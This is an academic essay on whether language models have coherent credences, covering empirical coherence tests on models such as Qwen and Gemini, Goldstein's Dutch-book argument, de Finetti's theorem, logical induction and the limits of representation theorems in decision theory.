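Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Its stated probabilities for the two instead summed to more than 1 on average, so no single set of credences fits both sets of probabilities. Li and colleagues had stopped Qwen from reasoning in writing before it answered. They cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for events and their complements were almost perfectly coherent.

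*From Prompts to Posteriors* shows that coherence can depend on whether related questions are asked in the same chat. It tested three models on 30 scenarios based on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. When the questions were asked in separate chats, most scenarios produced a violation for almost every combination of model and rule of probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% probability that it would not. It also gave a higher probability to Nvidia's share price closing below $140 than below $150. Slight variation between runs would produce some of these violations, because answers were drawn with some randomness and every deviation was counted, however small. When the related questions were asked within one chat, violations fell to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini and to a single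 scenario for Google's smaller Gemma 4.

Other tests concern how models revise probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the new credence in a hypothesis is proportional to the old credence times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models made nearly Bayesian revisions with some methods of taking in evidence, but seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb with others. The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong, in which case reasoning exactly from them preserves the errors.

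When a prompt supplies all the relevant probabilities, the correct revised probability can be calculated. In one example from *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Gemma had to identify a fictional protein from a measurement, and the correct probability for the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 when it answered immediately and 0.967 when it first reasoned in writing.

### Goldstein's argument from next-word prediction

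In 2024, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argued that next-word predictors are bound to be incoherent however large they become. Suppose someone asks a model, in separate sessions, how likely the home team is to win a football match, how likely a draw is, and how likely it is that one or the other will happen. In Goldstein's example, applied here to football, the model's token probabilities reflect three hypotheses about the chances:

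| Weight of the hypothesis | Win | Draw | Win or draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, but the probabilities the model writes are not. If the program always picks the most probable answer, the model writes 30% for a win and 40% for a draw, because each of those answers has a token probability of 0.4 and the alternatives have 0.3. It also writes 30% for "win or draw", because two hypotheses agree on that answer, giving it a token probability of 0.6. Someone who used these probabilities as betting prices would pay a total of $70 for $100 bets on a win and on a draw, sell a $100 bet on "win or draw" for $30, and lose $40 whatever the result. According to Goldstein, sampling answers at random makes the model even less coherent.

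Goldstein extends the argument to choices. A model that is unsure how to rank three options may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and pay a little for each trade. Goldstein suggests that people could use such trades to drain the resources of a hostile AI system.

The argument's two main premises are that the token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning they reflect a single view of the propositions behind the questions, and that the model is uncertain which number to write. It depends mostly on the second premise. A person with the same uncertainty about the chances would average them, giving 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21% for a win. The same method gives 25% for a draw and 46% for a win or a draw, which is coherent because 21% + 25% = 46%. A network could do this averaging internally and then give nearly all its token probability to "21%".

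Goldstein anticipates this reply and answers that training works against it. People write many different things about likelihoods, so a model that predicts their text well will spread its probability over many numbers, and training also penalises extreme predictions. This argument is plausible for a model that has only been pre-trained, but much weaker for chatbots, because fine-tuning can reward a model for writing a good number, whatever range of numbers people would write. Goldstein mentions fine-tuning in a footnote but treats it as irrelevant.

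Andrews and Sarkar's results count against the premise for at least one model. They asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times at temperature 1, with a different random seed each time, and 95% of the answers were identical across all five attempts. The model therefore seems to have little uncertainty about which number to write. Its numbers are still incoherent, so the incoherence must come largely from something other than this uncertainty. This suggests that semantic coherence fails too, since a model that was nearly certain of every answer and drew them all from a single view would give coherent answers.

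The size of the violations also matters. Goldstein's imaginary model loses $40 on $300 of bets, or 0.133 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 lost more than that on average, while GPT-OSS-120B lost about 65 times less. Both models write text token by token, so that can't explain the difference. No model in the study was perfectly coherent when it answered one question at a time, which fits Goldstein's title. But Goldstein also wants to cast doubt on whether language models have beliefs. Since most theorists allow believers some incoherence, as Goldstein concedes, the violations would have to be pervasive and serious to support that doubt.

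Further training seems to reduce violations of coherence. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the reward didn't include coherence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reports that even among models with only pre-training, which are closest to Goldstein's pure next-word predictors, the larger and more capable ones revise their credences more coherently. Goldstein accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within a single conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account. A hostile system that remembered its earlier trades might therefore stop accepting such trades.

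### What incoherent answers reveal

Some apparent incoherence is due to the questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats Nvidia closing below $100 on some day in 2026 as the same event as its shares dipping below $100 at least once that year. Shares can dip during the day and recover before the close, so a coherent forecaster could give the dip a higher probability. Andrews and Sarkar's note about a gut feeling of 70% causes a similar problem, because they added it to the questions about each event and about its complement. Each session presented the 70% as the requester's opinion about the event in question, so a forecaster who deferred to it would answer 70% both times. The notes about coffee and a phone battery were irrelevant to the events, so they can't justify incoherent answers in this way.

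Incoherence in stated probabilities may come from how a model reports its credences or from the credences themselves. When asked about single labels one at a time, Jev gave them an average probability of 0.38, although the probabilities of three exclusive labels must average 1/3. Its credences could be coherent but reported with a general tendency towards "yes", or the credences themselves could be too high. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution, so incoherent answers can also be sincere.

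Tests across separate sessions have a further problem if credences belong to an instance rather than to the model. In that case, 14 sessions involve 14 instances that each answer one question, and a single probability for an uncertain event is always coherent. The bettor would be exploiting disagreement between instances, as if 14 analysts had read the same file and each had priced one bet. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout a batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Andrews and Sarkar did this, but if credences belong to instances, their test would still combine the answers of 14 separate ones.

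In the basic version of the test, the stock's returns come before the question. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations for the returns should be the same in all 14 sessions, and only the processing of the question and what follows can differ. Since GPT-OSS-120B also repeats most of its answers, the disagreement is a stable feature of the model. If the model has a credence about tomorrow's return before it reaches the question, that credence could already be incoherent, or the incoherence could arise when the model turns it into an answer.

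*From Prompts to Posteriors* argues that incoherence across chats reflects the lack of a persistent common representation, because models become much more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. But a model that has written 0.4 for an event can get 0.6 for its negation by subtraction. Coherence within a chat therefore shows that the model can apply the rule that the two probabilities sum to 1, but not whether a common representation lies behind its separate answers.

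Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its "true" beliefs. They add that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent, whatever events one asks about. A model that had memorised the actual returns would also get a perfect score of zero, so the measure cannot distinguish the two.

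## How many different credences coherence permits

A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% has coherent credences, and so does one who is certain that every stock will fall. To see how many other coherent forecasters are possible, we can count the numbers each is free to choose.

### Counting the free numbers

As in the geometric proof of de Finetti's theorem, a coherent credence in a proposition is the total weight of the atoms in which it is true, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With *m* atoms, any *m* − 1 of the weights therefore determine the last. Andrews and Sarkar's stock test had four atoms, one for each range of returns, so three weights determined a coherent model's answers to all 14 questions.

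The number of atoms grows quickly with the number of logically independent propositions, meaning propositions for which every combination of truth and falsity is possible. Two have four atoms, three have eight, and ten have 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves 1,023 free numbers. Giving a credence in each of the ten propositions fixes only ten of those numbers. The other 1,013 describe how the propositions depend on one another, such as how likely the third is if the first and the seventh are true.

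Coherence is still a strong requirement. The 1,024 atoms can be combined into 2¹⁰²⁴ different propositions, a number with 309 digits, and the 1,023 free numbers fix the credence in every one of them. But coherence only relates credences to one another and doesn't require any of them to match anything else.

### Reshuffling the atoms

If we rearrange the weights of a coherent function among the atoms, the result is also coherent, because the weights are still non-negative and sum to 1. For example, if Omar has coherent credences about rain and wind tomorrow, and we swap the weight of each atom with that of its opposite, the resulting credences are also coherent.

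| Atom | Omar's weight | Weight after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rain, no wind | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wind, no rain | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Omar has credence 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in wind, and so 0.3 in no rain and 0.4 in no wind. The exchange swaps the credence in each basic proposition with the credence in its negation, which leaves Omar with credence 0.3 in rain and 0.4 in wind. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either set of credences. The same exchange works for any number of logically independent propositions.

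Swapping each basic proposition with its negation can make credences incoherent when the propositions are logically related. For example, credences of 0.5 in a win, 0.3 in a draw and 0.2 in a loss are coherent, but the swap gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which sum to 2 instead of 1. We can still reorder the three original credences coherently, for instance by swapping those for a win and a loss.

Reordering also leaves the size of any incoherence unchanged if a test covers every combination of atoms, as the stock test did. If a model confused large rises with large falls in all its answers, a bettor's guaranteed profit against it would not change. Andrews accepts this limit, writing that a model could satisfy all the axioms of rational choice with a terrible prior (the credences it starts from). Researchers who use coherence tests to search for beliefs inside a network face a similar problem.

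### What coherence does fix

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, and let *x* be their credence in "A and B". Then the atom in which only A is true must have weight 0.6 − *x*, the one in which only B is true 0.5 − *x*, and the one in which neither is true *x* − 0.1. None of these weights can be negative, so *x* must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and any value in that range is coherent.

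Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives a credence of 0.3 that A and B are both true, which is right only for someone who thinks that A has no bearing on B. At the bottom of the range, the credence in B given A is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, and at the top it is 5/6. Two coherent people can therefore have the same credences in A and in B, but when they learn that A is true, one can raise their credence in B while the other lowers it. The range can be wider with more propositions. Someone with credence 0.9 in each of ten logically independent propositions can coherently have any credence from 0 to 0.9 that all ten are true.

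De Finetti's fundamental theorem of probability covers the general case. As *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) presents it, coherent credences in finitely many propositions either determine the credence in a further proposition or allow any value in a closed interval. The interval may run from 0 to 1, in which case the earlier credences don't restrict the new one.

The ends of the interval come from packages of bets on the earlier propositions. Suppose someone buys $1 bets on A and on B and borrows $1, to be repaid whatever happens. The package pays $1 if both are true, nothing if exactly one is, and −$1 if neither is, so it never pays more than a $1 bet on "A and B". It costs 60 + 50 − 100 = 10 cents, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is the 50-cent price of a bet on B alone, which never pays less than the bet on both. Coherence determines a credence exactly when some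 package pays the same as the new bet in every case. For example, a bet on "A or B" pays the same as bets on A and on B minus a bet on "A and B", so its credence must be 1.1 − *x*.

### Intervals and sets of probability functions

De Finetti thought people should settle on a single number, but according to *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, he didn't explain how to choose one within the interval. Someone who has no idea how A and B are connected may see no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.2. On a rival view, their credence in "A and B" is the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.5. They would buy a bet that pays $1 if A and B are both true for up to 10 cents and sell one for 50 cents or more, and they may refuse to trade at prices in between.

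Another way to represent such a state is with a set of probability functions. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) describes the lower envelope theorem, which links the two representations. Roughly, a person's highest buying prices are coherent, in a sense that allows a gap between buying and selling prices, exactly when they are the lowest expected values given by some set of probability functions. A set can also hold information that intervals leave out. Someone may be sure that two coins have the same bias but know only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Every function in the set then gives both coins the same probability of heads, but the separate intervals for the two coins don't record that the biases are equal.

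Imprecise credences remove the need for an arbitrary number, but coherence still doesn't determine which interval to use. An interval from 0.2 to 0.4 for "A and B" is also coherent, and so are infinitely many others. Imprecise credences also behave oddly when evidence arrives. In an example from *Constriction for sets of probabilities*, a person tosses a fair coin twice and has credence 1/2 in heads on each toss, but has no opinion about how the tosses are connected. The probability *p* of two heads can then be anything from 0 to 1/2. The probability of heads on the second toss becomes 2*p* if the first lands heads and 1 − 2*p* if it lands tails, and both range from 0 to 1. The person therefore knows in advance that looking at the first toss will replace a precise credence about the second with no opinion at all, an effect statisticians call dilation.

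### Norms beyond coherence

Philosophers have proposed further requirements on rational credences, and regularity is among the mildest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a regular function as one that gives every consistent proposition a probability above 0. This rules out the forecaster who is certain of a 150% rise, but not one with credence 0.999999 in it. All 1,023 numbers remain free as long as no atom gets a weight of 0. The usual objection concerns infinite cases. At most ten exclusive outcomes can each have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. A dartboard has too many points for these groups to cover them all, so some points must get probability 0 even though the dart could land on them.

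The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle ties credence to objective chance. Someone who knows that the chance of rain is 0.6, and has no other relevant information, should have credence 0.6 in rain. If they are unsure of the chance, they should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. With credence 1/2 that the chance is 0.6 and credence 1/2 that it is 0.2, they should have credence 0.4 in rain. The principle doesn't determine how to divide credence between the two chances, and it gives no guidance where nobody knows of any relevant chances, such as on who wrote an anonymous letter. It also needs an exception for someone who has already seen how a fair coin landed. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible, and critics object that inadmissible evidence is hard to define in general.

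*The Principles of Probability* (2025) describes the principle of indifference as the idea that we should give equal probabilities to sentences about which we are equally ignorant. Applied to the atoms, it fixes every free number. But someone who knows nothing about a football match could give a win probability 1/2, by dividing the possibilities into a win and anything else, or 1/3, by dividing them into a win, a draw and a loss. *The Principles of Probability* calls the principle intuitively self-evident but notes that it leads to apparent paradoxes and has lacked a rigorous formulation.

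Always using the finest division doesn't solve the problem. Ten tosses of a coin of unknown bias have 1,024 possible sequences. If all of these are equally probable, the credence in heads on the tenth toss is still 1/2 after nine heads in a row, so someone who reasons this way can never learn that the coin is biased. We could instead treat the eleven possible totals of heads, from zero to ten, as equally probable and divide each total's probability equally among the sequences that produce it. The probability of heads on the first nine tosses is then 1/10, and the probability of heads on all ten is 1/11, so after nine heads the credence in a tenth is 10/11. Both assignments apply indifference, the first to sequences and the second to totals. The second seems much more sensible for a coin of unknown bias, but we need a reason other than indifference to choose it.

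*The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) uses these norms to sort Bayesians, who model belief with probabilities. Radical subjective Bayesians accept coherence but reject both the Principal Principle and indifference. Moderate ones accept the Principal Principle but not indifference, and objective Bayesians accept both. In 2015, Hawthorne and colleagues argued that the moderate position is inconsistent because the Principal Principle entails indifference. The 2017 paper rejects this conclusion.

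Conditionalization is a rule for updating credences. In its strict form, someone who becomes certain of E, and of nothing stronger, should adopt their old credences given E. For example, someone with credence 0.6 in A and 0.3 in "A and B" who learns only A should then have credence 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 in B. The starting credences and the evidence then determine all later credences, but the rule does not limit the starting credences.

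Conditionalization also excludes few later states. Any coherent set of credences that assigns E credence 1 could have resulted from conditionalizing on E. The starting credences could have been an equal mixture of that set and a coherent set that assigns E credence 0. An observer who sees only the present credences therefore can't tell whether their owner broke the rule on learning E.

One objection to strict conditionalization is that evidence rarely makes anyone certain. The rule also conflicts with regularity, since learning E reduces the credence in every possibility in which E is false to 0. Richard Jeffrey proposed a version for uncertain evidence. Suppose a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight raises someone's credence that it is green to 0.7. Under Jeffrey's rule, their new credence in any other claim should be the average of their old credences in it given that the cloth is green and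 given that it isn't, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. But the rule doesn't determine whether the glimpse should have raised their credence to 0.7 or to some other number.

Subjective Bayesians often reply that starting credences matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose Anna and Ben know that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.7 or 0.3. Anna's credence that it is 0.7 is 0.99, while Ben's is 0.01. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Once there have been ten more heads than tails, the odds have grown about 4,800-fold, so Ben's credence is 0.98 and Anna's is almost 1.

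Anna's and Ben's credences converge because they see the same tosses, conditionalize on them, and agree on how probable heads is under each hypothesis. Neither gives a credence of 0 to a hypothesis that the other takes seriously. The tosses also keep distinguishing between the hypotheses, which present evidence could not do for two theories that differ only in what they predict for the next century. Even then, the number of tosses needed depends on the starting credence. Someone who started at one in a million would still be at about 0.005 when Ben reached 0.98, and for any number of tosses, a low enough coherent starting credence would still be low afterwards.

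Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, think Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead is not enough reason to dismiss all long-run guarantees. Scientists sensibly rely on results about very large samples when they know that convergence is reasonably fast. We can calculate the speed of convergence for Anna and Ben, but only because we know their initial credences.

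### Whether evidence permits more than one credence

Jackson and LaFore's *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* defines credal permissivism as the view that a body of evidence can make more than one credence in a proposition rational. On this view, two doctors who read the same patient's record and arrive at credences of 0.05 and 0.10 in kidney disease could both be rational. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that a body of evidence makes exactly one attitude rational. Permissivists may still think that only a few credences are reasonable, so permissivism is much stricter than coherence alone.

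Permissivists can point to careful scientists and jurors who share their evidence and disagree without any obvious mistake. They can explain these disagreements by differences in how much people value simple theories, or in how they balance the risk of error against the chance of being right. Defenders of uniqueness reply that people seldom share all their evidence and that mistakes are often hard to see. They also ask why anyone should care about an opinion that the evidence doesn't favour over its rivals. Roger White pressed this point in 2005, arguing that if the evidence permitted both belief in a defendant's guilt and belief in their innocence, a juror could apparently do just as well by picking one at random. Permissivists answer that the choice isn't arbitrary by the juror's own standards, though their opponents can ask what justifies those standards.

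*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues that permissivists can't explain why some evidence is permissive, or how permissive it is. It is fair to ask for an explanation, but defenders of uniqueness must likewise explain why a record supports a credence of 0.07 rather than 0.08. The problems with the principle of indifference suggest that this will be hard to do.

Another objection to permissivism concerns people at the edge of the permitted range. Suppose the rational credences run from 0.05 to 0.10, and a doctor with credence 0.10 isn't sure where the range ends. A credence of 0.07 looks safer, since it is rational wherever the edge turns out to be. Schultheis (2018) argues that permissivism therefore permits credences that are dominated by others. Bradley replies in *Uniqueness and Modesty* (2021) that permissivists can plausibly block the argument, and traces the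 dispute to whether we should be certain that our own credences are rational. Philosophers haven't settled the matter. Even if there is only one rational credence, as uniqueness claims, that doesn't give us a method for finding it.

### Reasoners who cannot see every logical consequence

Coherence is also too strict in one respect, because it requires credence 1 in every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A credence of about 0.1 would be more sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

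More computing time wouldn't fully solve the problem. Mercier and colleagues find that no program can compute a probability function over all the sentences of arithmetic that gives probability 1 to everything provable from the standard axioms. Some of these functions are computable in the limit, meaning that a program's successive outputs for each sentence approach the right value, but we can't tell from the program how close they are at any stage. If we also require the probability of "some number has this property" to be the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has it, then every arithmetical truth gets probability 1, and no formula of arithmetic can even define the function.

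Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the ban on Dutch books. They treat a reasoner's credences on each day as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves more and more theorems. Traders buy and sell shares, and the time a trader takes to work out its strategy for day *n* can grow no faster than a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no time-limited trader of this kind exploits the market.

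If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. Once the deductive process has proved the sentence, each new share brings a guaranteed gain of 50 cents, so the trader's profits grow without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved. Suppose "P or Q" is provable but neither P nor Q is, and the trader buys ten shares of P at 20 cents and ten of Q at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true. A trader who could repeat this purchase forever would exploit the market.

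Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can satisfy the criterion. Strategies must respond continuously to prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. Because of this, the program can find prices at which a given trader would not trade. It sets such prices for a combination of traders, and adds more traders to the combination every day.

The criterion also constrains the probabilities a reasoner assigns before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and each output takes far longer to compute than the last. For large enough *n*, a reasoner who satisfies the criterion will, by day *n*, give the three possible outputs on the *n*th input probabilities that sum to nearly 1, long before anyone can run the program that far. If the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the reasoner will also learn to give each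 one a probability of about 0.1 of being a 7. In the limit, the probabilities are fully coherent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements one has neither proved nor disproved.

These guarantees all concern the long run. Logical induction explains how a limited reasoner could approach coherence, but it allows any beliefs at all on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market satisfies the criterion. A market that satisfies it would still do so if we set every price on day 23 to 0, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", or replaced the first thousand days' prices with arbitrary numbers. A finite record of a reasoner's credences therefore can't violate the criterion, whereas two credences can be enough to violate coherence.

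### What one should believe and what a system believes

Suppose that uniqueness is true and that the clinic's record supports a credence of exactly 0.05 that the patient has kidney disease. The model ought then to have that credence, but we could infer that it does only if we had evidence that it follows the norm.

The same is true of Omar. If he knows that the chances of rain and wind are 0.7 and 0.6, the Principal Principle rules out the reshuffled credences of 0.3 and 0.4 as a rational response to what he knows. But people can respond irrationally, so we can't use the principle to work out which of the two sets of credences Omar has. Whether he takes an umbrella is some evidence, provided we also know how much he minds getting wet.

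## Different beliefs behind the same choices

We can't work out both Omar's credences and his utilities from a single choice, such as whether he takes his umbrella. Ramsey thought we could do so from a large pattern of choices, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to support him. If someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they choose as if they were maximising expected utility, and only one probability function fits their choices. Theorems that derive both a credence function and a utility function from preferences are called representation theorems.

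### From preferences to numbers

In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. For example, taking an umbrella leads to a dry walk if it rains and a needless burden if it doesn't. Savage assumed that the agent has preferences over all such assignments, including ones nobody could carry out, and that these preferences are complete and transitive. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states must not affect which act the agent prefers. Another axiom, as *Context-dependent Utilities* explains it, is that the agent's preference between two fixed consequences is the same whichever event is given. The agent's choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the prize either. The remaining axioms are more technical and require infinitely many states.

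Savage derived credences before utilities. He counted someone as more confident in E than in F if they would rather win a prize if E happens than win the same prize if F happens. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* shows how such comparisons can produce numerical credences. Suppose a gambler at a four-horse race is indifferent between betting on the first horse and betting on the other three together, and has no preference among those three. The gambler's credence must be 1/2 for the first horse and 1/6 for each of the others. Further choices then reveal the utilities.

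Ramsey worked in the opposite order. He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. If the agent is indifferent between a gamble that gives a good prize if the proposition is true and a bad one if it is false, and the reverse gamble, their credence in it is 1/2. A prize that they value as much as either gamble has a utility halfway between those of the two prizes, and repeating this step builds a utility scale. Suppose the best prize on the scale has utility 1 and the worst 0. If the agent is indifferent between a certain prize of utility 0.7 and a gamble that gives the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, their credence in rain is 0.7.

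Utilities derived in this way have an arbitrary zero and unit, as temperatures do. The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique, but only if we combine it with utilities by the expected utility rule and those utilities don't depend on the state. If we relax either condition, other probability functions can represent the same preferences.

### Prizes that are worth more in some states

Ruth and Sam are farmers. Ruth has credence 0.5 in a good harvest, and an extra $1,000 is worth one unit of utility to her whether or not the harvest fails. Sam has credence 0.8 in a good harvest, and an extra $1,000 is worth 0.625 units to him if the harvest is good and 2.5 units if it fails. An insurer offers each of them a policy that costs $4,000 if the harvest is good and pays $6,000 if it fails.

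| Farmer | Contribution of a good harvest | Contribution of a failed harvest | Expected utility of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 × (−4) = −2 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 1 |
| Sam | 0.8 × 0.625 × (−4) = −2 | 0.2 × 2.5 × 6 = 3 | 1 |

Both farmers buy the policy. They will also agree about every other option, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, which is Ruth's credence in each state.

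We can construct such a rival with any credences above 0. The multiplier for each state is Ruth's credence in it divided by the rival's. A farmer who is 99% sure of a good harvest will make the same choices as Ruth if the multipliers are about 0.505 for a good harvest and 50 otherwise. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that when an agent doesn't rule out any state, choices that maximise expected utility don't narrow down the agent's credences in those states at all.

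Savage's axioms do exclude some preferences that depend on the state, such as preferring an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain but an ice cream to an umbrella in the sun. Sam doesn't violate them, because he prefers more money to less whether the harvest is good or fails. He is also indifferent between winning $1,000 if the harvest is good and winning it if the harvest fails, so Savage's method would give him a credence of 0.5 in each. Ramsey's method would go wrong in the same way, unless we knew that the harvest was not ethically neutral for Sam. Baccelli objects that requiring ethical neutrality largely assumes away the problem, since an agent's choices don't show whether the requirement is met.

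One reply is to stipulate that utility doesn't depend on the state, but we would still have to say which goods have constant utility. Suppose a dollar buys one sack of grain after a good harvest and half a sack after a failure. Ruth is indifferent between $1 if the harvest is good and $1 if it fails, so if dollars have constant utility, her credences are 1/2 and 1/2. She must also be indifferent between a whole sack after a good harvest and half a sack after a failure. If grain has constant utility instead, her credences are 1/3 for a good harvest and 2/3 for a failure. Baccelli gets the same numbers from an example of Schervish and colleagues with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the event. The stipulation is fine if we only want to predict what farmers will buy, but we can't use it to find out whether Sam expects his crop to fail.

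We can learn more from an agent's choices when the agent can influence the outcome, as the economist Jacques Drèze showed in 1961. Suppose Ruth can irrigate her land for free, raising her credence in a good harvest from 0.5 to 0.75. She does so whenever a good harvest would pay her more than a failure. If we try to explain all her choices with Sam's utilities, her credences on irrigated land have to be 0.75/0.625 = 1.2 and 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, which sum to 1.3 instead of 1. The only pair of multipliers that works is 1 and 1, so her choices now determine her credences. This holds only if, in each state, money is worth the same to her whether or not she irrigates, and we can't confirm that from her choices. Baccelli shows that some rules other than expected utility also narrow down the credences. One of them ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability functions. But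 a set inferred this way may reflect the agent's caution as well as their beliefs.

### Zynda's alternative belief function

The philosopher Lyle Zynda found a different kind of rival, which leaves the utilities alone and changes the rule for combining them with beliefs. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, replaces each probability *p* with a degree of belief

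b = 9p + 1

Degrees of belief then run from 1 for an impossibility to 10 for a certainty. They aren't probabilities on any scale we could get by multiplying alone. Ruth's are 5.5 for a good harvest and 5.5 for a failure, which add up to 11, although she gives 10 to the certainty that one or the other will happen. In place of expected utility, she maximises the sum of

b(E)·u(E) − u(E)

over the events E that determine what she gets, where u(E) is the utility of what she gets if E happens. For the insurance policy, a good harvest contributes 5.5 × (−4) + 4 = −18 and a failure contributes 5.5 × 6 − 6 = 27. The total is 9, or nine times the policy's expected utility. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, the same is true of every option, and the two rules always rank options in the same order.

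We can therefore represent Ruth either as an expected utility maximiser with coherent credences or as someone with incoherent degrees of belief who follows Zynda's rule. Zynda concludes that someone who can be represented as having subjective probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. Those who argue from representation theorems to coherent credences can then treat talk of credences as a useful device that describes nothing in the mind, treat credences as purely qualitative, or find a further reason, such as simplicity, to think that the probabilistic representation is the true one.

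### Meacham and Weisberg's objections

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that representing a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk doesn't make it one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, because it uses only his preferences.

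We might object that this isn't possible, because a state that no longer influences preference is no longer a credence. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on a claim about how credence and preference are connected, and that no such claim follows from the theorem. They argue that the claim fails whether we treat it as empirical or as a definition.

As an empirical claim, the theorem conflicts with how people behave. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the drive and the saving are the same. Psychologists have also found people whose preferences aren't transitive. Even as an approximation, the theorem describes people less well than other theories do, including prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give some probabilities too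 much weight. If we claim only that the theorem would describe people who satisfied the axioms, we have no evidence about such people, and they might be like Sam.

A definition avoids these problems, but it implies that people who violate the axioms have no credences. It also makes the advice to maximise expected utility empty, because everyone who has credences in the defined sense already follows it. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence as a theoretical notion, based on everyday ideas such as confidence, that psychologists can refine.

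The argument that people *ought* to have coherent credences has a similar gap. Suppose that Jones would get the most expected utility from drinking a glass of good whisky, but pours it down the sink. If his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, they satisfy the axioms, and the theorem gives no grounds for criticising him. David Christensen's proposed repair, like his version of the Dutch book argument, relies on a normative link between credences and choices. He says that anyone who is more confident in B than in A ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. Meacham and Weisberg answer that many incoherent belief functions satisfy this rule too. One of them turns each probability *p* below 1 into 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that 0, 0.5 and 0.9 become −1, 0 and 8, which are in the same order.

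Because of these objections, we cannot infer credences from a representation theorem alone, but choices can still be evidence of credence when we have separate reasons for an assumption about the utilities.

### Choosing the simplest representation

Zynda mentions simplicity as one reason for preferring the probabilistic representation. Ordinary expected utility is simpler than his rule, which subtracts a term only to cancel the 1 he added. But the simplest account of someone's choices can be false, as it is for one of the two farmers. The simplest account of Ruth's choices gives her credences of 0.5 and a single utility for each sum of money. Sam makes the same choices, so the same account is simplest for him, even though it is false. Any standard based only on choices must give the two farmers the same credences, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

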